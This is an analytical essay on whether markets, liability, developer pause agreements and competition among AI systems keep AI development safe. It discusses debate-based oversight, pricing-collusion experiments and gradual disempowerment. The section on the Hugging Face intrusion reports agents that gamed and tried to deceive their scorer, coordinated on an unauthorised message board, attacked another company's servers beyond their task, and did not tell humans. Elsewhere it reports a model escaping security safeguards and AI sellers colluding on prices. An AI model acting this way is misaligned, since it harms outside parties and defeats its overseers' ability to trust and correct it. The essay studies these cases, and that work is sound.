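Sacks tells Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that their wish to slow down is purely altruistic. He may be right, but their motives matter less than he suggests. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive in a market by making money, whatever they were trying to do. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes his criterion, "Realized profits, not maximum profits". Even if firms acted at random, the survivors would tend to be those whose actions happened to suit the market.

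A developer that is careful only to please customers can therefore do as well as one that is careful out of conviction. Where customers don't pay for care, the sincere developer bears the extra cost and is at a disadvantage in a market that selects by profit. Motives matter most in those cases, because nothing else would make a company careful.

Realised profit also depends on luck. Suppose ten careful and ten careless developers start at the same size. The careful ones grow by 15 percent a year. The careless ones grow by 30 percent, but each has a one in ten chance every year of an accident that closes it down. After three years, about seven careless developers remain, and they are the largest companies in the industry. Despite the failures, the careless group is also slightly larger in total, at 16.0 times one company's starting size against 15.2 for the careful group. An investor who studied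 the largest companies and copied their methods would therefore copy their carelessness as well.

The careful group would do better if the yearly chance of a fatal accident rose above about 11.5 percent. So accidents can make a market reward safety, but only if they are frequent enough and the company that causes them bears the cost.

The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian hadn't explained how successful behaviour gets preserved and copied. If a firm succeeds by chance, it may not know what to repeat, and other firms can't learn from its success. This matters for safety because outsiders can see that a developer is growing but not which of its precautions helped. Winter also pointed out that selection is weaker when competition is weak. A rich company with few rivals can keep unprofitable habits, whether they are good or bad.

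### Harm to people who aren't customers

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company. OpenAI's customers could still use ChatGPT as before, so they had little reason of their own to leave.

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million a year. It saves the developer's customers $4 million in damage and strangers $50 million. The total benefit far exceeds the cost, but customers will pay at most $4 million for the precaution, so a company that cares only about profit won't take it. The company would take it if it expected courts to make it pay more than 12 percent of the strangers' losses.

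Sacks relies on this kind of liability when he says developers face massive exposure if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. But victims have to discover which model attacked them and prove that the developer was at fault, and a company can't pay out more than it has. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few developers could pay for that. The smallest could pay almost none of it, so the threat of a lawsuit restrains them least.

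Harm to strangers can still matter to customers indirectly. An agent that breaks into another company's servers against instructions might also damage its own user's servers, so a cautious buyer would treat the break-in as a warning. This doesn't apply to misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack is satisfied if he gets it.

Some buyers also want fewer restrictions for reasons that have nothing to do with crime. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell into a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on the use of its models. Such limits mostly protect people other than the buyer, and a buyer who finds them inconvenient has a reason to prefer a supplier without them. Competition then works against the developer with stricter rules, even if its model is better.

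There is little sign that customers punished any developer for the incidents of 2026. According to unnamed sources quoted by Axios, OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion in late September, up from a reported figure of over $40 billion in mid-August. The rise is so steep that the two figures may not measure the same thing. They also don't show how fast revenue would have grown without the incidents. OpenAI released a much more capable model in early September, and revenue from it could easily have hidden the loss of some worried customers.

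The one report of customers reacting to safety news, Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, describes customers who were unsettled by pledges to slow down. They may have feared slower progress, or the warnings that came with the pledges may have frightened them. If they feared slower progress, they were putting pressure on developers not to slow down for safety.

### Holding back alone

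Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company expects of itself as its models become more dangerous. It used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This closely resembles the race model's last column, where the winner's lead limits how much safety it can maintain. It also fits poorly with the idea of a race to the top, in which the careful developer is expected to pull its rivals towards its own standards, because here the rivals' progress helped to determine the standard.

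OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing the model to a limited set of users. In September it paused again, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says this pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

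So developers do sometimes hold back without an agreement that makes their rivals do the same, but it is less clear that they were sacrificing anything for other people's sake. A model that exceeds its authority is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and Sacks would say that OpenAI was giving customers what they want. OpenAI also acted after things had gone wrong, when the downsides of carrying on were unusually easy to see.

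Anthropic's latest delay is a better test because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

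Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for part of the delay.

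Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when pretraining starts. In October, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its public share sale. The post accepts that something in the schedule did move, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it notes that Anthropic kept releasing new products, including two models on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading.

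The prospectus is more informative about the market than the announcement. Anthropic warned investors in it that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of how large the effects would be. Still, a company confident that safety attracts customers would have less reason to expect these effects.

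Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches, and by 16 percent over the day, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese edition of UA.News' article. But on the same day a broker recommended the shares, and the company joined the MSCI stock indexes, which forces some funds to buy them. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the extra caution, but it makes it less likely that they thought it ruinous.

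Anthropic was also well placed to absorb the delay. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leader that gives up part of its lead for safety is acting as the race model predicts. A company doing the same from third or fourth place would be stronger evidence for the race to the top. Meta may have come closer to that in September, when Mark Zuckerberg said that it had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

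Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how developers build and test their models, rather than being fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. In the race model, developers do choose the risk, as Amodei argues. But each team's best choice depends on what the others do, and they can all end up choosing a risk that none of them wants.

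### Holding back together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders.

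The next table uses the race model to show how much an agreement could change. It assumes five teams with an enmity of 1, a µ of 2 and no knowledge of anyone's capability. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4. The other rows follow from the model's rules, though Armstrong and colleagues don't work them out.

| What the teams do | Chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
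| All choose 0.4 | 20% each | 60% |
| One chooses total safety, the rest stay at 0.4 | 3% for the careful team | 58% |
| All choose total safety | 20% each | 0% |
| All promise total safety, but one secretly drops to 0.7 | 35% for the cheat | 11% |

A team that holds back alone gives up most of its chance of winning and hardly reduces the danger, because a less careful team nearly always wins in its place. If all five hold back, nobody's chance of winning changes and the danger disappears. But each team then has a reason to cheat, because cheating raises its chance of ending up with a working AI from 20 to about 25 percent, even after allowing for the disasters it might cause. Each team therefore needs some way to check on the others.

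Amodei's September plan follows this logic fairly closely. Anthropic took the first step alone by promising access to outside evaluators, who could check whether a company was keeping its commitments. The second step is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and the third is for governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. OpenAI has since called for common standards too, so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems don't lose out to faster ones.

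Agreements between developers to slow AI development may be illegal in the United States. Rivals who jointly restrict output risk breaking competition law, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a pact to slow development could be seen as restricting output or holding back innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start showing that its models were safe. That is true of work a company does by itself, but it leaves open whether rivals may legally agree on how fast to develop AI.

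Sacks thinks the legal problem is a pretext. In the longer version of his post in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he says that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly at the frontier and can simply slow down. The race model gives his argument some support, since in the earlier table two teams always run a lower risk of disaster than five with the same enmity and knowledge. But competition law makes it difficult for the two companies to count on each other, and without that assurance, each would be holding back alone.

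The suspicion of a cartel has some basis. Each new generation of models costs far more to train than the last, so companies that slowed down together would save a lot of money. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would also burden newcomers, who can least afford to comply. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but the two drug makers in Collina and colleagues' theory gave honest advice only because they were rivals. Having fewer AI companies could make a disaster less likely but leave customers worse served.

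An agreement to slow down must also include the developers who would otherwise overtake its members. Getting all the leading companies to agree on how to do it is already proving difficult, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. Amodei wants regulation that covers every leading US company, including the unwilling ones, but he puts the US lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far more than that lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research at the slowest pace that kept it ahead.

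## Whether competing AI systems keep one another in check

Developers who agree to hold back need a way to catch any that cheat, and people can't check everything that thousands of AI agents do. Some writers suggest having other AI systems do part of the checking. If each system gained by exposing its rivals' misconduct, competition might protect people even where customers and developers can't see what the systems are doing.

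### Paying AI systems to inform

The physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin proposed that competing AI systems could keep one another in check in a 2023 essay for Wired, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. In a blog post about the essay, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) writes that most people imagine AI as a corporation's slave, a blob that spreads everywhere, or one all-powerful machine. He thinks all three lead to disaster, and he wants the most powerful AI systems to be separate individuals that others can identify and hold responsible.

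Brin would then reward systems for "tattling" on their rivals, perhaps with memory and processing power. Systems that grew more capable and behaved well could reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, which would stop any one system from getting too big to compete with. An AI system's fitness would depend partly on what its rivals could find out about it. A podcast interview by the engineering company Jacobs (2023) uses the term *reciprocal accountability* for the general idea.

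Brin models competition among AI systems on the way people already check one another in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. A defence lawyer, for example, looks for holes in the prosecution's case because her job is to win, and the court learns from what she finds. Courts and sports also rely on judges and referees, and Brin agreed when a reader pointed out that competition among AI systems would need them too. He also expects some systems to cheat, and says people must at some point trust AI systems, as parents must trust their children.

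The referee's job would be hard, because a reward for accusations attracts false ones. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 AI systems are misbehaving, and their rivals accuse 90 percent of the guilty and 5 percent of the innocent. That makes 9 true accusations and about 50 false ones, so only 15 percent are true. The referee could fine accusers whose claims it rejects. If the fine equals the reward, a system can expect to gain by accusing a rival whenever the referee is more likely than not to believe the accusation. This works well only if the referee can tell true accusations from false ones, because a persuasive lie would otherwise earn the same reward as the truth.

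### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expects AI systems to restrain one another more directly. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he says that many developers will build AI systems and some will make theirs safe. He expects a contest of "my good AI against your bad AI", in which people can use the safe systems against any that go rogue.

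His main example is propaganda. A hostile government might build an AI system to persuade voters, but it would have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would be at least as clever and would discard the message like spam. He thinks nobody will get far enough ahead to overwhelm these defences, because breakthroughs spread quickly. He says other researchers reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, within three months. Luke Muehlhauser quotes an earlier and not entirely serious version of the argument, in which a specialised AI built only to destroy a hostile general AI would beat it if both had the same resources.

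Spam filters work, but a single failure hardly matters. A filter that stops 99 percent of attempts lets through about one in a hundred, which is excellent for scam emails. If each attempt is an attack on a hospital's computers, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of a hundred gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An attacker can also look for a hospital that never installed the defence.

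The rapid spread of breakthroughs also helps both attackers and defenders. It stops any one attacker from getting far ahead, but it gives many more people the means to attack. LeCun answers that bad people won't have better technology than good people. That may be true, and it would be enough if defending were about as easy as attacking. He describes the history of technology as a cat-and-mouse game between advances and countermeasures, but the countermeasure usually comes second, and the amount of harm done before it arrives depends on the weapon.

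LeCun's argument also requires the good AI to stay good. In the same interview, he accepts that language models are not controllable and hopes for a different design, which would choose its answers by pursuing set objectives within built-in limits. The systems that could police other AI today are mostly language models, so his argument gives less support to using them than it seems to.

### Debate

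The most precise version of the idea appears in *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal assumes that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

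A long sum shows why that might be so. One debater claims a false total for 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to check only one of the numbers. The other, honest debater asks for the totals of the first and second halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must be false too. The honest debater picks a false one and asks for the totals of its two halves, and so on. After ten rounds a single number is left, and the judge can check it. If the original total was right, the same procedure exposes a false objection instead.

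Irving and colleagues made a more general version of this argument using a comparison from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who reads one side's proof can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers have proofs that are quick to check. If the same judge hears a debate between perfect players, it can settle questions in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 percent with random pixels to 88.9 percent when two debaters chose the pixels.

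Experiments with language models have given more mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88 percent correctly, compared with 60 percent without help, and weaker language models acting as judges answered 76 percent correctly, compared with 48 percent. Kenton and colleagues tested more kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but on other tasks, such as mathematics, this benefit was inconsistent.

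The premise fails if the honest debater knows that a claim is false but can't find the mistake. In 2020, Christiano and Beth Barnes described this as the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. In the example of the sum, the honest debater would know the total was wrong but not which half to question. A dishonest debater can produce an argument with a thousand plausible steps, one of them wrong, without either debater knowing which, so the honest debater can only guess where the flaw is.

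*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy. One AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true, and the prover tries to show that these probabilities are off. The estimator can respond to a suspicious argument by spreading its doubt over many steps, so it no longer has to find the flaw. The paper proves that an honest system can win without much more computing power than its opponent, but only for arguments whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. Many real arguments may not meet this condition.

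The rules of debate make the debaters rivals, since one's loss is the other's gain. Two commercial AI systems, by contrast, may both do better by leaving each other alone.

### When rivals would rather cooperate

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, 2024) tested whether competing AI systems keep one another's prices down. Agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over hundreds of rounds. Each saw the earlier prices and its own profits, and was told to maximise its firm's long-run profit. Nobody told the agents to collude and they couldn't talk to each other, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level. Their written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war.

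Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. A shopkeeper could easily choose wording that leads to more collusion without realising it. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues let AI sellers in a simulated market message each other. This made the sellers more likely to collude, though how much depended on the model and on outside pressure, such as oversight.

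These markets were simple and the agents had little else to consider, so the experiments don't show how common collusion is in real markets. But they are evidence against assuming that rival AI systems will compete. The sellers offered the same product to the same customers, and they still found it worthwhile to collude.

The same arithmetic applies to Brin's informers. Suppose two AI systems each gain 10 units a round from an arrangement that harms people, and the arrangement has a 90 percent chance of surviving each round. Keeping quiet is then worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 100 units on average, so a reward of 50 won't persuade either system to report it. But if each thinks there is also an even chance in every round that the other will report it, the arrangement's chance of surviving the round falls to 45 percent. Keeping quiet is then worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 18 units, so the same reward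 is enough. Competition authorities already use this against cartels by sparing the first member to confess. The reward works mainly by making the members distrust one another, so it would work less well on AI systems that could predict each other's choices, as copies of one model might.

Cooperation can also spread through selection. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. In each round, a donor decided how much of its money to give to another agent, which received twice that amount. If two agents each give the other 5 units, both end up 5 units better off, but an agent that receives the same donation and gives nothing gains 10. The donor had some information about how the recipient had treated others. The richer half of each generation survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies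 before devising their own.

Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. Gemini 1.5 Flash groups fell in between. The Claude groups did even better when donors could also pay to take money away from a recipient. Results varied a good deal between runs of the same model, so they depended partly on how the first generation happened to start.

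Everybody in the donor game was a player, so generosity made the whole group richer. In the pricing experiments, the customers were outside the group and paid more because the sellers cooperated. The same habits of rewarding partners and punishing defectors could therefore help or harm people, depending on whether they are inside the group. This complicates Brin's plan to give AI systems lasting identities so that people can hold them to account, because those identities could also let the systems remember who had informed on them.

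### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a large number of AI agents behaved when they could see one another misbehaving. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a test of hacking skills for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

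Some of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among these. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found they could leave each other notes on a shared system. Over the next few days, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of this effort went into fooling the program that would score the agents. Within hours they had worked out the answers they needed, but they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail anyone who had cheated. The scorer didn't check the record, so they could have just handed in the answers. Instead they divided up the work of deceiving it, which led some of them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90 percent of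 the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before it began.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because it would be manipulation, and the agent that had suggested the plan dropped it. Agents did restrain one another, but rarely, and the agent that vetoed the email was probably helping with the rest of the attack.

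In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only between three and six agents that considered reporting what others were doing, and none of them told a human. Some decided it wasn't their job, or saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Others reported their concerns to the message board, as though the group were the proper authority.

Some agents went further and gave up their own chance of passing, ending their runs early or risking breaking them to find out something useful to the others. Agents rarely traded favours explicitly, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none trying to benefit from the group without contributing. Their cooperation looks more like that of Vallinder and Hughes's generous groups than that of a cartel, though OpenAI and Hugging Face were outside the group.

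OpenAI traces the cooperation partly to training. It trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they generalised from this to improvised channels. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the more serious unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. Training also rewarded some solutions that agents had reached by breaking out of their tasks. Training therefore selected for teamwork and results, but did little to select for reporting teammates.

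### What the intrusion shows about rivals

These agents were not rivals in Brin's sense. They ran on two models from one company, and almost all the activity came from one of these, an unreleased research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt's summary (2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model. One agent's success did not hurt the others, they were all trying to get the same result from the same scorer, and nobody had offered them a reward for informing on one another.

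The intrusion is therefore good evidence that AI agents don't monitor one another just because there are many of them. It is much weaker evidence about agents from competing companies, which might well have behaved differently if they had something to gain by reporting each other. But companies will often run many copies of a single model, and then the agents best placed to notice misconduct will run on the same model as the one responsible. Even agents from different companies may overlook the same misconduct, just as rival providers can share a bias.

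Some encouraging evidence supports a narrower kind of check, in which a model's only job is to judge an agent and it has no part in the agent's task. OpenAI offers customers a separate model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out, but it had not used this reviewer in the test. In preliminary experiments, it later ran the reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI was assessing its own product after the event, and the agents had not been trying to get past that reviewer. Still, the result suggests that what a model does when it sees misconduct depends a good deal on the job it has been given.

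The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they used AI to check AI. They searched the material with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in credits. It missed some things, including tampering by the agent that had started the message board. It also found ten apparent cases of agents considering whether to alert people, but several were false alarms. Wijk and colleagues add that they would have struggled to tell if the model had been misleading them.

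This case also counts against LeCun's hope that defence will keep up with attack. The attack on Hugging Face's systems began early on 11 July, and Hugging Face didn't shut the agents out until the 13th. By then many of the most active agents had stopped, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on the 19th. One case isn't enough to show whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, especially as OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

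An informer would also have needed somebody to act on its report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an earlier run of the same test, and the staff who investigated found agents using a shared system as a message board. According to OpenAI, the staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

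## What happens when humans are no longer the ones choosing

The staff who looked into that alarm were people, and they could have stopped the run. Customers who cancel a subscription and developers who discard a bad model are people too. But AI systems now recommend products, grade other models' answers and help build their successors. When an AI system makes a choice that a person used to make, it becomes a selector, and what spreads depends partly on what it tends to choose.

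### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose most of their influence over the world without any AI system trying to take it from them. They think economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want for two reasons. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people. A company needs workers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs somebody to believe it and pass it on. They think this need does more than deliberate steering to keep institutions serving people, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy that could run without people.

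In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of the economy's output for over a century. People earn wages by working and spend them on what they want, so companies compete to supply it. If AI can do the work more cheaply, the wages stop, and households have less money to influence what companies make. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people with others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could eventually do nearly any mental task, including new ones that arise.

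Wages might rise for a while before they fall. In one simple scenario, they grow while some tasks still need people, then collapse before AI has taken over the last of those tasks. So good wages in the early years would not show that the argument is wrong.

The argument about states is similar. Governments that rely on taxes from their citizens have a reason to educate them and listen to them. *Rentier states*, which are funded by oil or other outside income, depend on their citizens less and tend to give them less say. A government funded by taxes from AI companies could also come to give its citizens less say. It might also need fewer soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

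Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a competition among ideas to spread. Some ideas spread because they help people, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. In the past, a sufficiently destructive idea ruined the community that held it and disappeared with it. If AI systems pass ideas to one another, an idea can survive without a healthy human community. The paper's early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of later models' training data. A few lines of prompting can now bring out a similar character in models from other companies. Sydney has done little harm, but it shows that a pattern can last partly because AI systems can easily reproduce it.

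Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may struggle to stop this even if they notice it, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and because the remedies can weaken one another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would replace the lost wages, but it would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying against the tax.

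The claim that institutions serve people mainly because they need them is the least certain step in the argument. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one. Democracies also pay pensions to people who will never work again. But pensioners vote, many own their homes, and the workers who support them expect to be pensioners one day, which AI systems will not. These examples suggest that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, but they don't show for how long, or whether such institutions could survive if nearly everybody stopped being needed at once.

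### A toy model of a changing customer

Kulveit and colleagues describe this loss of influence without modelling the selection behind it, so the following toy model is an addition to their argument. Call a model together with its copies and successors a *line*. Each line puts a fraction *x* of its effort into serving people and the rest into serving organisations that AI systems run. Effort spent on one is lost to the other. If a fraction *s* of the growth on offer comes from serving people, then

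**growth = *s* × *x* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *x*)**

Moving a little effort towards people gains *s* and loses 1 − *s* per unit, so growth changes by 2*s* − 1 per unit, which is positive only if *s* is more than one half. In Price's equation, the covariance between growth and effort for people is 2*s* − 1 times the variance of that effort, so it also changes sign when *s* is one half.

Suppose one line puts 90 percent of its effort into serving people and another puts in 10 percent. When *s* is 0.6, their growth scores are 0.58 and 0.42, and the line that serves people takes over. When *s* falls to 0.4, the scores swap and the other line takes over, even if neither line has changed and people like the first one as much as before.

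The threshold is sharp because the trade-off is linear, meaning the last hour spent on a customer brings in as much as the first. Usually the first hours bring in the most. If returns instead grow with the square root of effort, the fastest-growing line divides its effort between people and AI-run organisations.

| Growth that comes from serving people | Effort for people in the fastest-growing line, linear returns | The same with square-root returns |
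|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 99% |
| 70% | 100% | 84% |
| 50% | Any amount | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 16% |
| 10% | 0% | 1% |

With square-root returns, the share of effort that goes to people falls gradually as they supply less of the growth, and they always get some. But when they supply a tenth of the growth, they get only about a hundredth of the effort.

The value of *s* depends on who pays at the end of the chain, which a list of customers may not show. An AI system that runs a warehouse for an AI-run supermarket still depends on shoppers, because the supermarket would cancel the contract if they stopped coming. If AI-run companies sell mostly to people, or pay their profits to people who spend them, *s* can stay high even when most transactions are between machines. It falls when AI-run organisations buy things for purposes that never lead back to a person, such as computing power for building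 more AI. Self-promoting machines in Ely and Szentes's economy similarly use up capacity that could have made goods.

The two kinds of effort also overlap. An AI-run company needs accurate invoices as much as a person does, and might check them more carefully, so replacing human buyers with AI buyers could improve selection for accuracy. The trade-off is harsher for things that only people need, such as food, or explanations that a person can follow.

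### What AI buyers seem to like

Letting AI systems shop for people changes what gets bought only if the systems choose differently from their users. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same models then had to recommend one item from each pair, based on a human-written text for one and an AI-written text for the other. A small group of people made the same kind of choice without knowing which texts were written by AI.

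| Items | Writer of the AI version | People who chose the AI version | Models that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The difference is largest for products, where people preferred the human advertisements and models preferred the AI ones. If sales followed these percentages, advertisements by GPT-4 would outsell human ones once about 26 percent of shoppers let an AI assistant choose for them. For advertisements by GPT-3.5, the threshold would be about 57 percent. A style that most people like less could therefore outsell the one they prefer while most shoppers still chose for themselves.

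These figures are rough because only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, and they were research assistants rather than shoppers. The models are also old, and newer ones may choose differently. Because both advertisements described the same product, an assistant with this preference would not have left its user worse off, but it would hurt sellers who don't use AI to write. Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to a good model a "gate tax" on people who want to sell to AI buyers.

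It isn't clear why the models preferred AI prose. They weren't told who had written each text. *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), a letter about the study, questions whether recognition of an AI author explains the result. The models may simply favour certain habits of style that AI writing happens to have.

A later analysis of the same data supports that reading. If models recognised and favoured their own writing, each should prefer its own text by more than its general taste for AI prose would predict. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) estimates this extra preference at 1.9 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis could reliably detect a preference of about 3.4 points, so a smaller one may exist. But all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the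 time.

Because the models all favour the same style of prose, rival assistants are less likely to correct one another than if each favoured only its own. A seller can use that one style for all of them, and a user who switches assistants gets much the same choices. If each model favoured only its own prose, a seller who wrote for one would do worse with the others.

The order in which options appear can also sway AI buyers, although no shopper would care about it. Żatuchin looked at 27 sets of comparisons that recorded which text came first. In the median set, order decided the choice for 40 percent of items, with the model picking the first text in both orders or the second text in both orders. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this effect mostly cancels out in their averages. In a real market it wouldn't, and sellers would compete for position on the list.

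### AI that helps to build its successors

An AI assistant that prefers certain advertisements affects what people buy, and an AI system that works on the next model could also affect which traits that model inherits. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how far the company had automated its research and development. In August, its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February.

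"Leads" here means the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At this level, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. One level down, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. Over 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development had reached at least that lower level, but Claude did not work without people in any area the company measured. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

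The 26 percent figure measures who does the work, not who decides what to keep. A supervisor who reads the results and rejects most of them is still choosing, but one who approves everything is not, even if their formal role is the same.

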